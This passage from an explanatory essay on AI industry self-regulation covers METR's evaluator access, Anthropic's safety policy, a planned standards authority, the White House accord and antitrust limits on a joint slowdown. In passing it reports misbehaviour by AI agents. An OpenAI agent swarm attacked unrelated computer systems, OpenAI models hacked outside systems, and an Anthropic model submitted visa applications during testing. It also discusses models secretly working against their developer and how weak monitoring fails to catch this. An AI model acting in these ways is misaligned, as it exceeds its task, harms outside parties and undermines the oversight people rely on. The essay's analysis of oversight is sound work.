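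In each of these cases, the people who refused also had the authority to approve. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve releases, and the board could replace the chief executive. At OpenAI, the leadership decides, subject to the board's committee. A company could reverse its decision next month without outside permission, although it would have to explain the change to customers, employees and journalists who remember its earlier statements.

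### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Until recently, outsiders who checked these companies saw mostly what the companies chose to write down. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, from February. It agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. Later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

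In a pilot project that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR could read the models' raw reasoning and that the companies told it how they used and monitored AI internally. An INPO inspection is more thorough, but the four companies accepted more scrutiny than Responsible Care required of any chemical company before 2002.

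In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the risk that Anthropic's own models might secretly work against the company. They tentatively agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

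This result is much less reassuring than the word "low" makes it sound. If a model is safe because it is weak, each improvement makes it less safe, and Anthropic had reported that improvements were coming faster.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR had much wider access to private data for its November review of automated research. Anthropic could again remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers about any removals and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. According to Zinner, the removed material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic relied on a few days later in its decision about the threshold.

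In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised to give outside evaluators deeper access to Anthropic. These embedded evaluators would have continuing access similar to that of employees. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei made the promise because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The evaluators had started work by November.

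An embedded evaluator works for somebody other than the AI company, whereas Boeing's authorised employees depended on Boeing for their salaries. But the evaluator lacks those employees' power to refuse an approval. In the two-laboratory game, embedding could substantially raise *q*, the chance that someone notices a breach, without changing *F*, the penalty. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, but those supervisors represent a government that can fine the bank or restrict its business.

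The evaluators' findings could still affect the company if they reach people with power over it. At Peach Bottom, INPO's warnings changed little until the regulator had closed the plant and Pate had written to the board. A public report that Anthropic had ignored its own policy might alarm investors, large customers and the engineers AI companies compete to hire. No embedded evaluator has yet published such a report, so how strongly they would react is unknown.

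Under its policy, Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether its judgements were right. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk reports. Before July, all employees with ordinary clearance could read them, but Anthropic narrowed the group to protect sensitive information as the company grew. Staff can report breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

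Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores were based only on public information, so a company that scored zero may have good security that it hasn't described. But when a company publishes nothing about a promise, outsiders cannot tell whether the promise was kept.

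### Can a company hold itself to its own rule?

Sceptics can doubt these limits without assuming bad faith, because executives at each of these companies write the rule, interpret the tests and propose the amendments while competing for customers and investors. Like Schelling's smoker, each company can release itself from its own promise. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company can publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

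AI companies argue that rules written before anyone understood the dangers have to change. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as grounds for stricter safeguards. A year later it concluded that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and decided that a model reaching that level would instead undergo further tests. A company that could not revise such a rule would waste money and attention on the wrong danger, as biologists did under the 1976 NIH guidelines. But NIH relaxed its guidelines only after new experiments and public hearings, whereas Anthropic publishes its reasons and every change of wording, and outsiders can comment afterwards.

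Anthropic defended the February rewrite by arguing that if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anyone who accepts the payoffs in the two-laboratory table has to take this argument seriously. But every developer, including the careless ones, can make the same argument about the others, so it can justify all of them going ahead at once.

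Amodei argues that good practice spreads between companies, in what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible policy, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the policy. He gives no figures, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published their safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, which offers some support. Clauses that let a company loosen its rules if rivals do not follow similar ones have also spread among these three companies.

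Amodei also concedes that a company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic has reduced the danger overall therefore depends on how much it has raised its rivals' standards and how much it has sped them up, and nobody has measured either.

SB 53, a California law passed in 2025 with Anthropic's support, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the state seek up to $1 million for each violation. For companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computing, that fine is small compared with the value of releasing a model a few months earlier. Anthropic also handles its SB 53 obligations in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it could break a promise in the policy without necessarily breaking the law.

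## An industry-wide body and a White House accord for AI

A safety framework binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can always argue that a careless rival leaves it no choice but to depart from it. In 2026 the leading AI developers began to plan rules for the whole industry, modeled on the stock market's. Six companies also signed an accord at the White House.

### What FINRA can do to a broker

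The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices American stockbrokers, and the firms it regulates pay for it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. FINRA writes rules, sends examiners and can demand a firm's records. It can fine or suspend firms and individual brokers, and a firm it expels can no longer do business with the public. In the two-laboratory game, *F* can therefore be as large as a firm's whole business.

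The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules after public comment, can change them, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the case. The judges were troubled that a private body could close a firm before any public official reviewed the decision.

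Even with the SEC behind it, FINRA's predecessor failed badly. The National Association of Securities Dealers owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. The dealers bought shares at one price, sold them at a slightly higher one, and kept the difference. At the time, prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers in many popular stocks almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. If every dealer sticks to even eighths, the smallest possible gap between the two prices is 25 cents instead of 12.5, so dealers make at least $250 on 1,000 shares instead of $125.

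In August 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had failed to police its members. Dealers had harassed firms that offered better prices. They also had a great deal of influence over the association, which had not acted properly on the signs. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. Christie and Schultz had spotted the pattern in trading data, much as King and Lenox later used federal emissions data to test Responsible Care.

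An industry body for AI would pose the same danger. Rivals who meet to agree on safety can also agree to compete less, and their own association may be slow to stop them.

### From a proposal in July to a plan in September

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an AI version of FINRA on 14 July 2026. He thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people, was probably only a few years away (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He wanted a US-led body that would test the most powerful models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. AI companies would provide most of the money, because skilled testers and large-scale computing are expensive.

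Under his plan, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to complete it to offer a model in the United States.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was studying a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Three former officials and policy researchers welcomed the idea in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, but they saw problems that FINRA has never faced. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's best targets for spies, whereas brokers' records are not national security secrets. Certifying a model is also harder than checking a broker's past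 accounts, because nobody has a settled method for measuring what a model can do, and a developer may change the model after the test.

They were also uneasy about the funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings were far too generous. FINRA tries to limit such influence by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry. For AI, the three proposed that AI companies should not fund the writing of the standards but could pay for shared testing equipment.

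The debate shifted from testing to speed on Saturday 12 September, when Amodei called on the industry to make models more capable at a slower pace. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Anthropic would give evaluators access immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and finally governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

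Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive and carry out attacks, so researchers could put the extra time to use. He thought even a year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival developers backed him within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, everyone would know they were seeking regulatory capture or trying to influence the election.

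Amodei acknowledged that the lead American companies have over Chinese ones limits how far the American companies can slow down together. If the lead were eight months (an invented figure), they could slow down by at most eight months before a Chinese developer caught up. He hoped to gain a year or two, and gaining that much would depend on an agreement with China, which he expected to be the hardest part of his plan.

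On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body like the one Hassabis had proposed. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had just accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez also wanted guardrails, but objected to his largest competitors writing them. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, called the predictions of disaster irresponsible and unscientific.

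By 24 September the three companies had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed these details from The Information, a technology news site. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors, and operate without government oversight. The companies had originally wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

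Meta reportedly opposed the plan. If a developer that large stayed out, it could benefit from any trust the authority earned for the industry without following the authority's standards. FINRA does not have this problem because a broker cannot stay out and keep its customers.

### The accord of 29 September

Five days after that report, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the title Duball uses in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In the one-page text, each company promises internal controls on its models, internal and external auditors to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

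Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signers accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to.

The board committee could matter more than the accord's modest wording suggests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that while the companies were in Washington, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A safety team that reports only to executives has little recourse if they ignore it. At Peach Bottom, INPO's president had to write to the utility's board for the same reason. A committee that receives the auditors' reports directly would at least know about such warnings, though its members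 would still have to be willing to overrule the chief executive.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to deal with AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). From 2017 to 2020 Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

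The force had already taken a first "action" by then. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and this incident prompted the force to act (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

The accord itself had no deadlines until 3 December, when the force met the six companies and agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

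| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

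The controls are supposed to monitor for, among other things, models that enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", a White House phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after the year's hacking incidents. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they will start a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors need a standard to audit against, and if each company writes its own, all six auditors could give favourable opinions that nobody can compare.

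### What nobody can yet compel

The planned authority and the accord both resemble FINRA in outline. They lack most of its powers.

| Power | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make firms join | Yes, under federal law | No | No |
| Set rules | Yes, mostly with SEC approval | Would set common standards without government approval | Companies adopt internal standards |
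| Inspect | Sends its own examiners and can demand records | Would certify outside auditors | Each company hires an auditor |
| Punish | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not yet decided | No formal penalty |
| Supervisor | SEC | None in government | Super Intelligence Force, which relies on voluntary pledges |

Neither arrangement gives anyone the legal power to make a developer hand over an unreleased model, delay a release or slow its research. The authority could write such duties into a membership contract. But a member that disliked a ruling could resign and keep selling its models, whereas a broker that resigned from FINRA would have to stop doing business with the public.

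The government can still pressure a company without a specific law. In July Anthropic widened access to a model it had judged too dangerous for general release only after the federal government approved, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Such informal approval can be quick, but other companies cannot tell in advance what the government will demand, and the public cannot easily check whether the government treats companies alike.

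### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

The two laboratories in the earlier game both do better if they can make a binding agreement to hold back. American antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from making such agreements. If two bakeries agree to bake less bread, each makes more money and their customers pay more. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between rivals to limit output. To a customer, an agreement among AI companies to keep selling their old models for another six months looks much like the agreement between the bakeries.

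The companies would reply that they are preventing a disaster. The Supreme Court heard a similar defence in 1978 from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to cut corners and could make buildings and bridges unsafe. The court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, and that anyone who thought competition too dangerous in a particular trade had to make that case to Congress.

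Safety standards remained legal after the ruling. Competitors can usually agree on how to test a product or share warnings about a defect, as long as they do not use the work to keep rivals out. In one case, an executive at a company that made safety devices for boilers sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped obtain an official letter suggesting that a small competitor's device was unsafe, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. Gomez's complaint about a cartel concerns the same danger, that a company on the committee could write a standard its rivals would fail.

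FINRA has some protection from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises it. In 1975 the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had assigned the SEC to review them. A Standards Authority without government oversight could not rely on that protection. It could probably certify auditors and collect incident reports safely, but telling members to delay their models would carry the greatest legal risk. Hassabis wanted his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown, so the loss of federal supervision removed legal protection for one of its intended functions as well as a layer of checks.

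On 18 September, six days after the chief executives endorsed a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed AI business. The subscribers allege that the public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

Anyone who accuses the companies of collusion will have to show that they agreed. Executives who praise the same essay on the same day may each have their own reasons, and Altman and Hassabis did not announce a common limit. Public statements can still create legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had told stock analysts how the company would raise prices if its only major rival cooperated. The commission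 treated this as an invitation to collude, even without proof that the rival had accepted.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both have a point, because they were talking about different things. Any company can test its own model more thoroughly or keep it off the market, as OpenAI did in September and Anthropic did in November. But a company that slows down alone gets the worst result in the two-laboratory table if its rivals carry on. A waiver would help companies make the joint promise that none of them can make alone.

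In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published answers from antitrust experts it had questioned. Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could explain which kinds of cooperation the government considers harmless without giving the largest companies a general licence to collude. Andrew Ferguson is well placed to help because he is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

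Guidance sets out what the government's own lawyers will tolerate, but customers can still sue, as the September lawsuit shows. A court that finds an illegal agreement can award them three times their losses. Companies could probably accept this risk when they share test results, but a joint limit on the pace of research would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

### Who should hold the power

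Some critics want Congress and the courts to take over. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Liability doesn't require anyone to predict the accident. A court adds up the damage afterwards and makes the developer pay, which gives the developer a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

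Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all happen to suit Anthropic, which already does much of what he wants the government to require. Karpf doubts that outside evaluators can stay independent of a company that offers entry-level staff about $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn far less than the employees they sit beside, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If the AI companies' funders pay the evaluators just as well, the evaluators have another reason to be lenient. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned large fees from the energy company Enron and approved its misleading accounts until Enron collapsed.

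The same objection applies even more strongly to the accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. Financial auditors have this conflict of interest too, but they can lose their licences and investors can sue them. The AI auditors would be easier to trust if someone other than the company chose them, or if they had to report serious failures to the Super Intelligence Force.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, distrusts presidential control of AI oversight. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president controls nearly every federal agency, with the Federal Reserve as the exception. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency for AI, Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a release, and the Treasury's version of FINRA would report to a Treasury official. Gadinis points out that under any of these plans the president could fire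 the person in charge. A president could then use model approvals to reward friendly companies or punish hostile ones.

He recommends the route that accountants took. In 1973 their professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and they ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. From 2001 the people who wrote the standards worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

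This would address much of Karpf's worry about pay, and a president could not easily dictate a standard. But the accounting model relied heavily on governments. The accountants reformed their organization because they wanted the SEC's recognition, and companies follow the standards because regulators require it. An independent AI board would also need someone to enforce its standards, and in the United States that would probably be one of the agencies whose independence Gadinis doubts. FINRA has the same problem, because the SEC oversees it and the SEC's commissioners now answer to the president too.

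Supporters of the accord see its lightness as an advantage. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that several layers of auditing would help convince the public that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

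The best argument for these arrangements is speed. The companies went from a one-page text to dated commitments in under ten weeks, and a statute would probably have taken much longer. They can also correct a bad control without asking Congress. The accord starts ahead of Responsible Care, whose members went without compulsory outside checks for about 15 years. But the chemical companies' experience suggests that a board committee and regular meetings will help most with dangers that already cost the company money. If a model attacks a stranger's computers, the developer may be embarrassed, but the stranger pays for most of the damage.

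Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's remark implies that the accord could serve as the draft of a law, whereas Sacks's implies that it could be a reason not to pass one.

### What Amodei and the Paris signatories want next

Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in November. The companies already promise something close to three of them: risk assessments, testing with audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The accord has no equivalent of the other two, which are speed limits on AI that improves itself and slower development of frontier AI. Amodei still opposes a full halt, partly because he expects authoritarian states to keep developing AI.

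A law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that each obey the same statute have not made an agreement with one another. It would also apply to developers that refused to join the Standards Authority. The obstacle is political. Trump promised on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle" the technology, and it is hard to describe a speed limit as anything other than stifling it.

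Governments outside the United States have also mostly settled for promises. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Neither the American nor the Chinese government joined the Paris Call.

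The promise of outside testing adds little, because the words "where appropriate" let each company decide when it is needed. The shared alerts may be more useful. A developer can warn others about a new kind of failure without delaying a model or losing a customer, and antitrust law is unlikely to prevent it. Pilots and nuclear operators both had fatal or costly accidents after a warning from one company did not reach another. The Paris signatories have agreed to pass such warnings on, but a Google engineer will hear about an incident at OpenAI only if somebody shares the alert outside the group of signatories.
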